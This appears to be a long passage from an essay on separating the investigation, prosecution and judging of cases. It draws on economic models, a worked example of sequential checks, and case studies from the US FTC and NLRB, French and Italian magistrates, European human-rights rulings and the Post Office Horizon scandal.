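Taking turns can also make advocates more truthful. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) models two senders with opposed interests who know the facts and report publicly, one after the other. The first report determines how much the second sender must prove. In the equilibrium the paper describes, both tell the truth and the decision-maker learns everything she needs. Real advocates often don't know all the facts, so this is closer to a best case than to a description of courts.

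A judge can still go wrong by splitting the difference between the two sides. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) gives an example where the evidence averages 5, but one advocate presents only 9s and the other only 4s. A judge who averages equal numbers of each gets 6.5. Giving the advocates equal opportunities to present evidence, without forcing them to present equal amounts, leads to the correct decision in the limit. The advocate with fewer favourable facts then has less to show, and the judge should take that imbalance into account.

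### The price of silence

Officials may also find evidence and agree to hide it. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) model self-interested regulators who can make secret deals with the firm they regulate. A government can prevent such a deal by rewarding honest reports, but the reward must at least match what the regulator could get from the firm. In their model, dividing regulatory tasks and monitoring among several regulators can loosen this requirement and improve social welfare.

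An example with invented figures shows how this can work. Suppose one inspector checks the safety guard on a factory's press and another checks the wiring. If the wiring is sound, hiding the fact that the guard is missing saves the owner £30,000, because he keeps his operating licence. If the wiring is faulty, he loses the licence anyway, and hiding the missing guard saves him only £10,000. An inspector who has checked both knows when she can demand a £30,000 bribe. One who has checked only the guard doesn't know. If he wants to be sure the owner will pay, he can demand no more than £10,000, and a reward of that size is then enough to keep him honest.

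The result depends on the inspector's caution. According to Laffont and Martimort, it holds for different firm preferences and timings as long as regulators make "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its characteristics. A bolder inspector might demand £30,000 and risk a refusal. If the wiring is sound in four factories out of five, he collects £24,000 on average, so a £10,000 reward will not deter him.

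Collusion between the inspectors would also remove the benefit. Once they share their findings, they know as much as the single inspector did and can demand the same price. A ban on sharing is awkward for a government to impose, because investigators working on parts of the same case often have good reasons to share what they find.

Dividing regulation between two regulators may also make it less efficient. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) models a government with limited ability to commit to future policy. In the model, two regulators leave the firm with less profit from its private information than one would, but they also reduce allocative efficiency, meaning that resources go less fully to their most valuable uses.

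### Checks in series

Most institutions divide a case into stages, each with a check that can end it. Suppose an authority receives 1,000 cases, of which 200 are real violations and 800 are not. Each check passes 90% of the real violations and 20% of the other cases, and the authority convicts only when a case passes every check. The table also includes a panel of three officials who judge each case independently and decide by majority.

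| Arrangement | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Guilty let go |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 180 | 160 | 20 |
| Two independent checks | 162 | 32 | 38 |
| Three independent checks | 146 | 6 | 54 |
| Three checks, the last two always copying the first | 180 | 160 | 20 |
| Three checks, the last two copying the first in half the cases | 163 | 83 | 37 |
| Majority of a panel of three | 194 | 83 | 6 |

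With one check, almost half of the people convicted are innocent. With three independent checks, the share falls to about 4%, but the authority lets 54 guilty people go instead of 20. Each extra check also protects fewer innocent people than the one before. The second spares 128 innocent people and frees 18 more guilty ones, the third spares about 26 and frees 16, and a fourth would spare five and free nearly 15.

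The best number of checks therefore depends on how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. If the two errors are equally bad, the authority should use three checks. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad, it should use four. These answers ignore the cost of the checks, and a fine may call for a different weighting from a prison sentence or the closure of a factory.

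The results for three checks assume that errors are independent among innocent people and among guilty people, so that within each group a mistake at one stage doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. Officials who have never met can still make correlated errors if they all rely on the same misleading maintenance log, or if each receives the previous official's theory along with the file, as the crime analysts did in Kerstholt and Eikelboom's experiment. AI agents that share an underlying model may also make correlated errors.

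If the later officials follow the first in even half the cases, the authority convicts 83 innocent people instead of six. Two officials who check independently convict 32 innocent people, and almost as many guilty people as the officials who copy. An authority should probably give the second reviewer a separate source of evidence rather than add a third reviewer, if it has to choose.

The three-person panel convicts fewer innocent people than a single check and also lets fewer guilty people go, because one mistaken member cannot decide a case alone. A chain of three officials protects the innocent much better, since any of them can stop a case, but this also means that one official's error can end a sound case.

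### What the arithmetic leaves out

Extra checks take time and money. With three independent checks, the first official examines 1,000 cases, the second 340 and the third 194, so the number of examinations rises by about half rather than tripling. But a contested hearing usually costs much more than a look at a complaint. If each stage takes six months, a dangerous press may run for a year and a half before anyone orders the owner to repair it, unless the inspector can impose a temporary stop.

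Unless the authority pays for an engineer at every stage, later officials must depend on the first one's explanation of the press, which makes their errors less independent.

Information can get lost when one official hands a case to another. An inspector may have noticed wear on the press's bolts that suggested the guard had been off for months, but left this out of her report because it seemed obvious. If such omissions mean that the second and third checks each pass only 85% of real violations, the authority convicts 130 guilty people instead of 146, even though no official is less careful than before.

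The table also counts only convictions. Under three checks, 160 innocent people still go on to the second stage and suffer the harm of being accused, though later officials clear most of them. An early official may make this worse by sending doubtful cases forward, expecting later officials to stop the bad ones.

A chain also gives each body a veto, so a single captured body, one that serves the industry it is supposed to restrain, can protect a guilty firm. If each of three bodies independently has a one-in-ten chance of being captured, the chance that at least one will protect the firm is 27%. A politician who wants to ruin an innocent firm, however, must control all three. If he has a one-in-ten chance of controlling each body, again independently, his chance of success is one in a thousand. Separation in series is therefore much better at preventing persecution than at preventing favouritism.

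The argument from collusion has an important limit. In Laffont and Martimort's model, each regulator holds different information, so a firm that buys one regulator's silence may still be exposed by another. But when a single file passes from inspector to prosecutor to judge, the firm needs to corrupt only one of them, because any of them can stop the case. A government can weaken this veto by letting complainants challenge a decision to drop a case, but this also gives weak cases another way to go forward.

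### When one agency may do as well

If the later checks add little independent judgement, the money may do more good at the first stage. Suppose a combined agency spends it on better investigations, and its single check then passes 95% of cases against guilty people and 10% of cases against innocent people. It would convict 190 guilty people and 80 innocent ones. That is more guilty people and fewer innocent ones than three checks would convict if the later officials copied the first in half the cases, though three independent checks would still protect the innocent far better.

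It takes evidence to show whether real agencies judge more fairly after separation. In *The Behavior of Administrative Agencies*, first published in 1972, Posner (1974) tested a claim by Philip Elman, a former FTC commissioner, that agencies that both prosecute and judge cases are reluctant to dismiss them. Elman gave three reasons that did not depend on confirmation bias: dismissing a case amounts to admitting that the agency should never have brought it, rebuffs the staff who built it, and encourages others to break the law.

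The National Labor Relations Board, which hears complaints of unfair practices by employers and unions, offered a useful comparison because it separated the functions in two steps. Until October 1942 the Board itself approved every complaint. It then let its regional directors issue most of them. In 1947 Congress gave the power to a General Counsel appointed by the president. Posner sampled the Board's published decisions and set aside trivial dismissals:

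| Period | Who issued complaints | Contested cases | Dismissed at least in part | Dismissed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–41 | The Board | 51 | 37% | 12% |
| 1943–47 | Mostly regional directors | 89 | 45% | 24% |
| 1949–69 | An independent General Counsel | 482 | 40% | 18% |

Dismissals rose after the first step, as Elman would have predicted, but fell after the second, which went further. The early samples are also so small that chance could explain the eight-point rise in the broader measure. A fuller count from the Board's annual reports fits Elman's prediction better, with dismissals rising from 13% in 1943–47 to 23% in 1948–52. Posner suggests that dismissals could instead have risen because the number of contested cases had grown faster than the Board's resources, so the Board had less to spend on each one. In cases of discrimination against union members, where the law had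 not changed, complete dismissals were 18% before the 1947 reform and 19% in the later sample.

Posner also found little sign of bias at the FTC. Between 1935 and 1964, defendants won dismissals in 38% of its contested antitrust cases, compared with 39% of those the Justice Department had to prove in court. The commission dismissed 20% of cases when at least three of the commissioners who decided them had been in office when the complaint was issued, and 26% when two or fewer had been. That difference suggests bias but is not statistically significant, and in Ohlhausen's later count the difference went in the opposite direction.

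Posner calls his results "hardly definitive". They are evidence against a large effect of separation on dismissals. But like the SEC's success rates, they depend on which cases the agency brings, so they cannot show whether the Board and the FTC dismissed the right cases.

Posner says that separation apparently made the Board less efficient, at least in the short term, because the Board and the General Counsel had trouble coordinating. He does not measure this loss. He attributes the 1947 reform to politics, since employers' opposition to the Board was better organised than businesses' opposition to the FTC, and a slower Board would have suited employers.

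When a combined agency dismisses a case for lack of proof, its own staff must investigate later cases more thoroughly, so they can bring fewer of them. This could tempt commissioners to accept weak evidence, but it could also lead them to weigh the value of more proof against the cases they would have to give up. Even so, the FTC dismissed 60% of its contested antitrust cases in 1965. By 1969, an American Bar Association commission was criticising the agency for doing too little work, and Posner thinks the higher standards of proof were one reason its activity had declined.

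*The Combination of the Investigative and Prosecutorial Function and the Adjudicative Function* considers, separately from accuracy, whether enforcing European competition law would become slower or more expensive if the Commission had to prosecute in the EU's courts. The answer depends largely on how many companies would contest their cases. A separate court needs judges and staff however few cases it receives, but a full hearing adds costs only when a company refuses to settle.

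## Police, prosecutors and judges in criminal cases

Countries divide the work of a criminal case among officials in different ways. France gives its most serious investigations to a judge. Italy gives them to prosecutors, who belong to the same profession as the judges, and England leaves most of them to the police. But the Post Office in England both investigated and prosecuted the people who ran its branches, and helped to wrongly convict hundreds of them.

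### The examining magistrate

In France, police and prosecutors handle most criminal cases without an examining magistrate. For the most serious offences, such as murder and rape, the prosecutor must ask an examining magistrate to investigate, and may do so in other complicated cases. The magistrate is a judge with secure tenure who takes no orders from the government. She cannot open a case on her own initiative, but once she has one she can question suspects and witnesses, order searches and phone taps, appoint experts and direct the police. She must by law look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. She then either closes the case or sends the accused to a trial before other judges, at which the prosecutor argues for conviction.

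One official therefore searches for evidence on both sides. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, this works badly when the investigator's pay depends on the result. The magistrate's pay doesn't depend on the result, so the French system relies on her sense of duty. That sense of duty does not protect her from confirmation bias. She also rules on whether her own investigation has found enough evidence for a trial, which is part of the charging decision.

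The best-known failure of this system began in Outreau, a town in northern France. In 2001 Fabrice Burgaud, a magistrate in his first post, took charge of an inquiry into the sexual abuse of children there. Two couples eventually admitted abuse. But one of the mothers, Myriam Badaoui, and several children accused many other people, including a priest, a bailiff and a taxi driver. Most of them spent between one and three years in custody, and one died in prison before the trial. When the case reached court in 2004, Badaoui withdrew many of her accusations, then changed her story again. The court acquitted seven of the seventeen defendants. Six of the ten it convicted appealed, and a Paris court acquitted all six in December 2005.

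Burgaud did not make these mistakes alone. Since the start of 2001, French law had required a separate judge to decide whether suspects should stay in custody, and an appeal chamber reviewed those decisions. Dozens of judges and prosecutors dealt with the case, but most of them relied on the file that Burgaud had assembled, so their errors were far from independent. The case began to collapse at the trial, which was the first stage at which judges and jurors could watch the accusers answer questions in public.

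A parliamentary inquiry examined the Outreau affair in 2006. The following year Parliament voted to have teams of three magistrates, instead of one, run these investigations. Governments kept postponing the reform, partly because there were too few magistrates, and Parliament repealed it in 2016. Courts can still assign a second magistrate to a difficult case. It is unclear how much a team would have helped at Outreau, since three magistrates who work in the same office and believe the same theory of the case may notice little that one would miss.

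President Nicolas Sarkozy proposed in January 2009 to abolish the examining magistrate. That year, a committee he had appointed recommended that prosecutors run all investigations, with a judge to authorise intrusive measures and protect the suspect's rights. Supporters argued that nobody can be both a detective and a neutral judge. Opponents replied that French prosecutors answer to the minister of justice, so the plan would have let the government influence investigations of its own members and friends. The European Court of Human Rights strengthened this objection in 2010 by ruling that a French prosecutor was not independent enough to review a suspect's detention as a judicial officer. The government dropped the plan.

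### Italy's vote on separate careers

Italy had already made a similar change to the one Sarkozy proposed when it abolished its examining magistrates in 1989 and put prosecutors in charge of investigations. The French objection had less force there, because Italian prosecutors do not answer to a minister. They belong to the same profession as judges. This arrangement originally drew on the Napoleonic model, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). Prosecutors and judges take the same entrance examination and train together, and the Superior Council of the Magistracy governs the careers of both.

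Giorgia Meloni's government wanted to end this arrangement by amending the constitution. Its reform would have given judges and prosecutors separate careers and separate councils, and moved disciplinary cases to a new court of fifteen members. Council members would have been chosen by lot instead of elected by fellow magistrates. Euronews' *Meloni admits defeat as Italians reject judicial reform in major referendum* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the amendment in October 2025, but without the two-thirds majority that would have avoided a popular vote.

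Supporters of the reform object that the defence lawyer has to argue against a prosecutor who is the judge's professional colleague. The judge may also know that prosecutors sit on the council that decides her next promotion. According to JURIST's *Italy dispatch* (2026), supporters argued that separate careers would reduce these conflicts of interest and bring Italy into line with international standards. The justice minister, Carlo Nordio, said the reform would fix a "para-Mafia mechanism" among judges, meaning the way they handled their own affairs.

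Italian prosecutors belong to the same profession as judges and share their constitutional protection from politicians. Opponents feared that prosecutors might lose this protection as a smaller, separate body, if not immediately then through a later law. DW reports two other criticisms, that few Italian magistrates ever switch between the roles and that the reform would not speed up trials. The rarity of switching does little to answer the reformers' complaint, which was that judges and prosecutors are colleagues, whether or not they switch. But neither side could point to good evidence on whether Italian judges favour prosecutors because they are colleagues.

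Italians rejected the reform in a referendum on 22 and 23 March 2026. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice* gives the No vote as 53.75%. Reports of turnout range from 55.7% to nearly 59%. *Italian voters reject proposed judicial reforms in referendum* (Rainsford, 2026) notes that the campaign had turned into a vote on Meloni's government, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think of separate careers.

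The Italian dispute shows that separating prosecutors from judges can conflict with separating them from ministers. Moving prosecutors away from judges makes the trial look fairer, but it may let ministers influence whom they investigate. A country can avoid this by giving a separate prosecution service strong guarantees of independence. The Italian reformers said their service would have these guarantees, but their opponents did not trust the government not to weaken them.

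### When earlier involvement disqualifies a judge

European human rights law has focused more on what a judge has already done in a case than on the judge's profession. The leading ruling is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984). Belgium also has examining magistrates, called investigating judges in the judgment. Unlike their French counterparts, they could not send a case to trial themselves, but had to report to another judge, who decided. But Belgian law let them sit in the ordinary criminal courts, and even try people they had investigated.

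Albert De Cubber, a sales manager, was one of fifteen people accused of several hundred offences. The investigation of him lasted more than two years. A magistrate named Pilate conducted it for much of that time and signed one of the warrants for De Cubber's arrest. In June 1979 Pilate sat as one of the three judges at De Cubber's trial in Oudenaarde. The court convicted De Cubber on all but two counts and sentenced him to five years in prison on one set of charges and one year on another. An appeal court later cut the longer sentence to three years.

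The Strasbourg court applied two tests of impartiality. The first, the subjective test, is whether the judge was in fact biased. The court presumes that he was not until someone proves otherwise, and it found no proof against Pilate. The second, the objective test, is whether the judge's position gave the accused a legitimate reason to doubt his impartiality. The court ruled unanimously against Belgium on this second test.

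Pilate's earlier role counted against his sitting as a trial judge. He had investigated De Cubber in secret, without a defence lawyer present, and had wide powers to detain and question him. He knew the file far better than the other two judges did, so he might have formed an opinion in advance and had unusual influence over them. The trial court might also have had to rule on whether his own investigative measures were lawful. Belgium already barred investigating judges from trying the same cases on appeal or in its assize courts, which hear the gravest crimes, and the Strasbourg court saw no reason why ordinary defendants should have less protection.

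Belgium argued that its investigating judges were independent, gathered evidence for both sides and expressed no opinion on guilt. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that this argument had force but did not find it decisive. Belgium also argued that the appeal court, whose impartiality nobody questioned, had corrected any defect in the trial. The Court replied that a criminal court must itself be impartial, and that the appeal court had not treated Pilate's presence as a reason to cancel the original judgment. It distinguished ordinary criminal courts from professional and administrative bodies, where later review by a court can be enough.

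Belgium's last argument was that one judge would almost inevitably deal with different stages of the same case. Oudenaarde had six or seven judges regularly available, and the workload of such courts had more than doubled since 1970 without any increase in the number of judges. The Strasbourg court answered that states must organise their courts so that trials are fair, but it did not say how Belgium should pay for this.

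A judge can have some earlier involvement in a case and still try it. In *Piersack* (1982), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Belgium because the presiding judge had previously led the section of the prosecutor's office that handled the case. But in a Danish case in 1989, the court held that a judge who has made decisions before the trial, including ordering detention, may normally still try the accused. Denmark lost only because the judge had repeatedly detained the man under a rule that required a particularly strong suspicion of guilt, so the judge had already decided a question close to the one at trial.

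These rulings rest on what an accused person could reasonably fear, not on measurements of how judges behave. The Swedish experiment with judges gives some reason to think the court was too relaxed about detention, but a strict rule would burden small courts.

### England separates the police from the prosecutors

English trial judges do not investigate, so England had less trouble with judges like Pilate. But until the mid-1980s, the English police investigated most crimes, decided whom to charge and ran the prosecution. They often used lawyers, but as clients they could ignore their advice. A detective who believed he had caught the right person could therefore send a weak case to court without persuading anyone outside the force.

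A Royal Commission chaired by Sir Cyril Philips recommended in 1981 that a separate service conduct prosecutions. The Prosecution of Offences Act 1985 created the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which began work in 1986. Its head, the Director of Public Prosecutions, works under the general supervision of the Attorney General, a government minister. Under its current code, the CPS decides on charges in more serious or complex cases, while the police still charge suspects in the others.

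Prosecutors apply a two-stage test. At the evidential stage, they ask whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction, meaning that an impartial court that understood the law would be more likely than not to convict. A case that fails this stage must stop, however serious the alleged crime. If it passes, the prosecutor asks whether the public interest requires a prosecution, considering factors such as the harm done, the suspect's age and whether a lesser response would be enough.

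The division leaves the prosecutor dependent on the police. *Expert Report Volume 1*, the barrister Atkinson's analysis for the Post Office inquiry, explains that prosecutors may suggest lines of inquiry but cannot order the police to follow them. If the police refuse, the prosecutor's real power is to decline to charge. Unlike a French examining magistrate, who can fill a gap in the file herself, an English prosecutor has to ask the police to fill it. She may also never see the gap, because the police decide what goes into the file.

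In *The Case for the Prosecution* (1991), the criminologists Michael McConville, Andrew Sanders and Roger Leng found that the new Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) seldom stopped weak cases that the police wanted to pursue. They argued that the police built the file to support the charge, so a prosecutor who read only the file would rarely see the weakness. At that time the police also charged suspects before the CPS reviewed the case, so dropping it meant reversing a public decision.

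In 2003 Parliament moved the charging decision in more serious cases from the police to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), so that prosecutors would review them before charge. The share of cases that the CPS dropped after charge fell in the following years. Prosecutors may have been stopping weak cases earlier, or they may have become less willing to drop them once charged. The separation probably keeps some weak cases out of court, but the available figures do not show how many.

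England also never applied this separation to everyone. The Health and Safety Executive, which would deal with the factory owner's unguarded press, both investigates and prosecutes, and so does the Environment Agency. To compensate, according to Atkinson, the safety regulator requires an "approval officer" independent of the investigation to decide on charges. The 1985 Act also preserved everyone's right to bring a private prosecution, which the Post Office relied on, though the Director can take over such a prosecution at any stage.

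### The Post Office prosecutes its own branches

The Post Office had been prosecuting people since at least 1683, when one of its solicitors had duties that included pursuing people who robbed the mail. By the 2000s it had no special legal power to prosecute, and had to ask the police to make arrests. Most British retailers that caught a thief passed their evidence to the police. An internal paper in 2014 quoted one of the Post Office's own lawyers, who had advised that its prosecuting role was "perhaps anachronistic".

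In 2000 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, across its branches. Subpostmasters, who run these branches, often from their own shops, had to use it. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If there was less in the till, the subpostmaster had to make up the difference before the branch could start a new accounting period. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the software offered no way to dispute a figure, and the Post Office treated a shortfall as an undisputed debt even when the subpostmaster rang the helpline about it. Some subpostmasters borrowed money to pay. Others, who could not pay and feared losing their branches, signed accounts that wrongly showed a balance, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

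Many of the shortfalls did not exist. In 2019 a High Court judge, Sir Peter Fraser, found evidence of 22 software faults that had lasting effects on branch accounts. Fujitsu's staff could also alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, in ways that looked as if the subpostmaster had made the changes.

The Post Office was the alleged victim of these thefts, and it also investigated and prosecuted them. Its main evidence came from its own computer system, and it had a contractual claim to the missing money. It was a party in much the same sense as Coke's censors, although a court still gave the verdict. Before 2013, its policies left the final decision to prosecute with people inside the business. In 2011, for example, a lawyer advised on the evidence, but a senior security manager decided whether a prosecution was in the public interest. In November 2013, when most of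 the damage had been done, a policy required for the first time that the decision come from a lawyer independent of any department with a financial interest. Atkinson concludes that the earlier policies let the same person or group make the key decisions about both investigation and prosecution.

This combination affected what the Post Office looked for. Fujitsu held a record of every keystroke in a branch, which could have shown what had happened. But Fujitsu's contract limited how many requests the Post Office could make each year. In the case of Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, staff resisted a defence request for the data because of the cost. A disclosure officer in the same case listed an article about Horizon's reliability as sensitive because the defence could use it to blame the system. English law requires prosecutors to hand over material that might help the accused.

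An internal report from August 2010 shows the conflict of interest most clearly. Rod Ismay, the senior manager who wrote it, considered an independent review of Horizon. He warned that prosecutors would have to disclose the review in court, and that all Post Office prosecutions would have to stop if the Post Office appeared to doubt its own system. A prosecutor with no stake in Horizon would have had good reason to order a review, but the Post Office had reason to avoid one and did not commission one until 2012.

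In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that a Fujitsu engineer who had vouched for Horizon in court cases had known of at least two faults in it and not mentioned them. He told the Post Office to review its past cases. Weeks later he wrote again, after hearing that someone had ordered staff to destroy the minutes of a meeting about Horizon's faults. The Post Office stopped bringing its own prosecutions in about 2015, and the CPS took over.

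Counts of the victims differ. The BBC reports that prosecutors wrongly accused more than 900 subpostmasters, while The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* puts the number wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015 at around 1,000. The Post Office brought about 700 of the cases. The CPS and other public prosecutors brought most of the rest, including those in Scotland, where prosecutors are separate from the police and the Post Office could not bring its own prosecutions.

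Independent prosecutors had no reason to protect Horizon, but in these other cases they too relied on records from the Post Office and Fujitsu and obtained wrongful convictions. Taking the charging decision away from the Post Office would probably have prevented some of the injustice, especially where the Post Office knew something it preferred not to disclose. Preventing all of it would also have required the new prosecutor to insist on separate evidence that the money was missing.

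### Why the courts did not correct the error

The judges in these cases were fully independent of the Post Office. But many defendants pleaded guilty, so no court examined the evidence against them. Some did so after advice from lawyers who did not know about the faults. When a case did go to trial, the court usually had to choose between a shopkeeper who could not explain the shortfall and a national institution whose expert said that the system worked. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed that rule, and courts presumed that the computer had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

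Defendants could rarely produce that evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu had it. Each court also saw only one subpostmaster at a time. The Post Office could see that people across the country were reporting the same inexplicable losses, but it treated the growing number of convictions as proof that Horizon was sound. Two of the people who later won their appeals, Lisa Brennan and Harjinder Butoy, had appealed before and lost.

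The correction began in a civil court, where representatives of about 580 subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. Suing together let them compare their experiences, hire experts and obtain internal documents that no single defendant had seen. Fraser's findings gave the Criminal Cases Review Commission, a public body that investigates possible wrongful convictions, grounds to send 42 cases to the Court of Appeal. In April 2021 the court quashed 39 of the convictions and upheld the other three because it decided that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those cases. It ruled that the 39 defendants could not have had fair trials. According to Solicitors Journal's *Going postal*, it also ruled that the Post Office's conduct was an affront to the conscience of the court.

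Hundreds of other convictions remained, because each person had to appeal and many wanted nothing more to do with the courts. A television drama in January 2024 made the delay a national issue. That May, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. It quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland for theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences, provided the convictions met set conditions. Nobody had to apply or prove that Horizon had caused the shortfall. The Scottish Parliament passed its own version.

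The Act was an unusual breach of the separation between legislators and judges, because Parliament overturned verdicts without hearing the evidence in any of the cases. Ministers accepted that it might clear some guilty people and thought the speed justified this. The Act also left out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld, so someone who had appealed early and lost could end up worse off than someone who had never appealed.

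A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has been investigating since September 2020 and has been able to compel witnesses and documents since June 2021. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises the first part of his final report, which covers compensation and the "disastrous" effects on victims. Williams found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. He also found that senior people at the Post Office should have known that Horizon was faulty, but deferred the question of who was to blame to later volumes. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that by the end of September 2026 the compensation schemes had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people, many of whom had lost money without being prosecuted.

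The remaining five volumes of the Post Office Inquiry's report are late. Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (July 2026) that they were still some months away, partly because he must give everyone he intends to criticise a chance to respond. The law forbids him to decide whether anyone is criminally or civilly liable. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the police are waiting for his final report before they recommend charges to the CPS. Some victims are likely to die before prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone.

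## Keeping the functions apart inside one agency

The Post Office at least had to win its cases in courts it did not control. Many US agencies judge the cases they bring, and a company that disagrees with the result can only appeal afterwards. Since 1946 a company's main protection during such a case has been a rule that bars employees who investigated or prosecuted the case from helping to decide it. The rule does not cover the heads of the agency, who may approve a charge and later decide whether the evidence proves it.

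### The compromise of 1946

Congress ignored the Brownlow Committee's plan to divide the commissions because of "the turmoil of other issues", according to a legislative record from the Department of Justice (1946). In 1938 a Senate committee held hearings on a separate court for administrative cases. Two years later Congress passed a bill on agency procedure, but Roosevelt vetoed it, partly because a committee under his attorney general was about to finish its own study.

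In its 1941 report, that committee proposed leaving every function inside the agency but giving the hearings to a separate unit of officials who did no other work. Judge Wallace (1980), in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, quotes its two reasons. The first was that investigators who helped to decide a case would probably bring in facts they had learned privately, which the accused had never had a chance to challenge. The second was that a man who has "buried himself in one side of an issue" cannot judge it dispassionately. The first problem can arise without bias, since even an open-minded investigator can pass on a rumour.

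Congress accepted both reasons in the Administrative Procedure Act, which passed unanimously, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Act let agencies keep deciding their own cases, but protected the companies they regulated by separating the staff who accuse from the staff who help to judge.

### Section 554(d), clause by clause

Section 554(d) of the Act separates these functions, and it begins with the official who hears the evidence, now called an administrative law judge. She must write the first decision herself unless she becomes unavailable, so the agency cannot have one judge hear the witnesses and then pick another to decide. She may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all the parties have notice and a chance to take part. No one who investigates or prosecutes for the agency may supervise or direct her.

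The next sentence bars anyone who has investigated or prosecuted a case from taking part in the decision or advising on it, whether the administrative law judge is deciding or the agency's heads are reviewing her decision. They may still appear openly as a witness or as counsel. If a federal agency of this kind had charged the factory owner, the inspector could explain at the hearing how the press guard worked, and the owner's lawyer could question her, but she could not also explain it to the judge in private.

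The bar also covers any "factually related" case. If the agency separately charged the dealer who had sold the press, the inspector could not advise on the decision in that case either, because she had investigated the same machine. She could still advise on a case about an unrelated factory. The restriction depends on what someone has done in a particular case, so an agency can move experienced people between jobs.

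*Grolier* tested how far this goes. In 1972 the FTC charged Grolier, which sold encyclopaedias door to door, with deceptive sales practices. Near the end of the hearings, the third administrative law judge assigned to the case, Theodore von Brand, disclosed that he had been legal adviser to an FTC commissioner from 1963 to January 1971, while the FTC was investigating Grolier on and off. He did not remember working on Grolier. The FTC refused to remove him or to release records of his work as an adviser.

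Grolier argued that the law should treat von Brand as knowing about every investigation from those years. The FTC argued that the bar covered only people employed in its investigating and prosecuting branches. Wallace rejected both positions and held that a former adviser must step aside if he received private information about the case or developed a "will to win", whatever his job title, and even if he has forgotten what he learned. Grolier had to prove von Brand's involvement, but the FTC had to give it some information. The court set aside the order against Grolier and told the FTC to reconsider.

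The section has three exceptions. One covers applications for initial licences, where nobody is accused of wrongdoing and the decision often depends on technical questions that the agency's own engineers have studied. It does not cover revoking an existing licence. Another exception covers cases about the rates, facilities or practices of public utilities and carriers such as railways. It applies both to setting a rate for future customers, which resembles making policy, and to disputes over a company's practices, which can come close to an accusation of wrongdoing.

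The most important exception covers "the agency or a member or members of the body comprising the agency", meaning its heads. Congress reasoned that when one authority is responsible for both prosecution and decision, the people in charge have to be involved in both. Wallace thought the exception might also cover an adviser who must help a commissioner at both stages, but not a former adviser who has become an administrative law judge.

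Section 554(d) does not mention enforcement in the sense of carrying out the decision, but some agencies have their own rules on this. For certain penalty cases, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a rule, also titled *Separation of Functions*, that bars investigators and the officials who review their work from helping to decide on the penalty and from collecting it.

### One case at the SEC

Suppose the SEC suspects an investment adviser of overstating the value of a fund. The SEC's investigators and prosecutors both work in its Division of Enforcement. They can open an investigation without asking the commissioners and, with their director's approval, demand documents. Asimow describes the next steps as they stood in 2023.

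If the staff conclude that the adviser broke the law, they may send him a Wells notice, which summarises their findings and the charges they intend to recommend. He can answer in writing. The SEC must normally charge him within 180 days of the notice, so the staff often telephone or send an informal memo instead, and he replies with a "white paper". He can ask to see the investigative file, though the staff decide how much to show him.

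If the adviser's answer does not persuade the staff, they write an action memorandum to the five commissioners, often fifty to seventy-five pages long. In it they set out the evidence and the law, acknowledge the weaknesses in the case, respond to the adviser's arguments and recommend whether to proceed before an administrative law judge or in federal court. The commissioners discuss the memorandum and vote at a closed meeting, with the division heads and the SEC's general counsel present. They approve the great majority of these recommendations.

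The agency now separates the prosecutors from the people who decide the case. The prosecutors present their case to an administrative law judge, and the adviser's lawyers challenge it. Either side can ask the commissioners to review the judge's decision. During that review, the commissioners take confidential advice from a different group of lawyers, the Adjudication Group in the general counsel's office, while the prosecutors must file briefs like any other party.

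The separation does not extend to the commissioners, who decide whether the adviser is guilty. By then they may have discussed him privately with the prosecutors, read a candid account of the evidence against him and voted to charge him.

In practice, the commissioners may have changed between the charge and the decision. The SEC charged the fund manager George Jarkesy in March 2013, an administrative law judge ruled against him in October 2014, and the commissioners issued their decision in September 2020 (SEC, 2023). By then, every commissioner who had been in office when the SEC charged him had left. Part of the delay came from a 2018 Supreme Court ruling that the SEC had appointed its judges improperly.

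The SEC has used this route less since the Supreme Court decided in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that defendants facing civil penalties for fraud are entitled to a jury. The commissioners still hear appeals from administrative law judges in other cases, according to the SEC's *Administrative Proceedings* page as of 2026.

Other agencies separate the functions at a different point. The Federal Communications Commission does not treat most civil penalty cases as adjudication, so its prosecutors can speak privately to the commissioners at every stage. The company is protected at the last step, because the commission cannot collect the penalty itself and must ask the Department of Justice to sue in a federal court, which examines the case afresh. Asimow heard that it is hard to get the department to sue over small penalties, so this protection may also let some companies avoid paying what they owe.

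### Why let the heads approve charges?

Asimow thinks agency heads should approve charges wherever the caseload allows, because nobody else checks this decision. Courts will not review a decision to charge, and presidents and Congress seldom intervene in single cases. Most companies settle, which leaves nothing to appeal and makes the charge the only decision the agency ever makes about them.

An agency also cannot pursue every violation, and by choosing which cases to bring it decides which parts of the law to develop. Asimow argues that presidential appointees should make that choice, not career prosecutors, who may want a dramatic case to advance their careers or easy ones to improve their numbers. Prosecutors have a reason to be thorough and balanced when they must write a memorandum for people they will face again next month.

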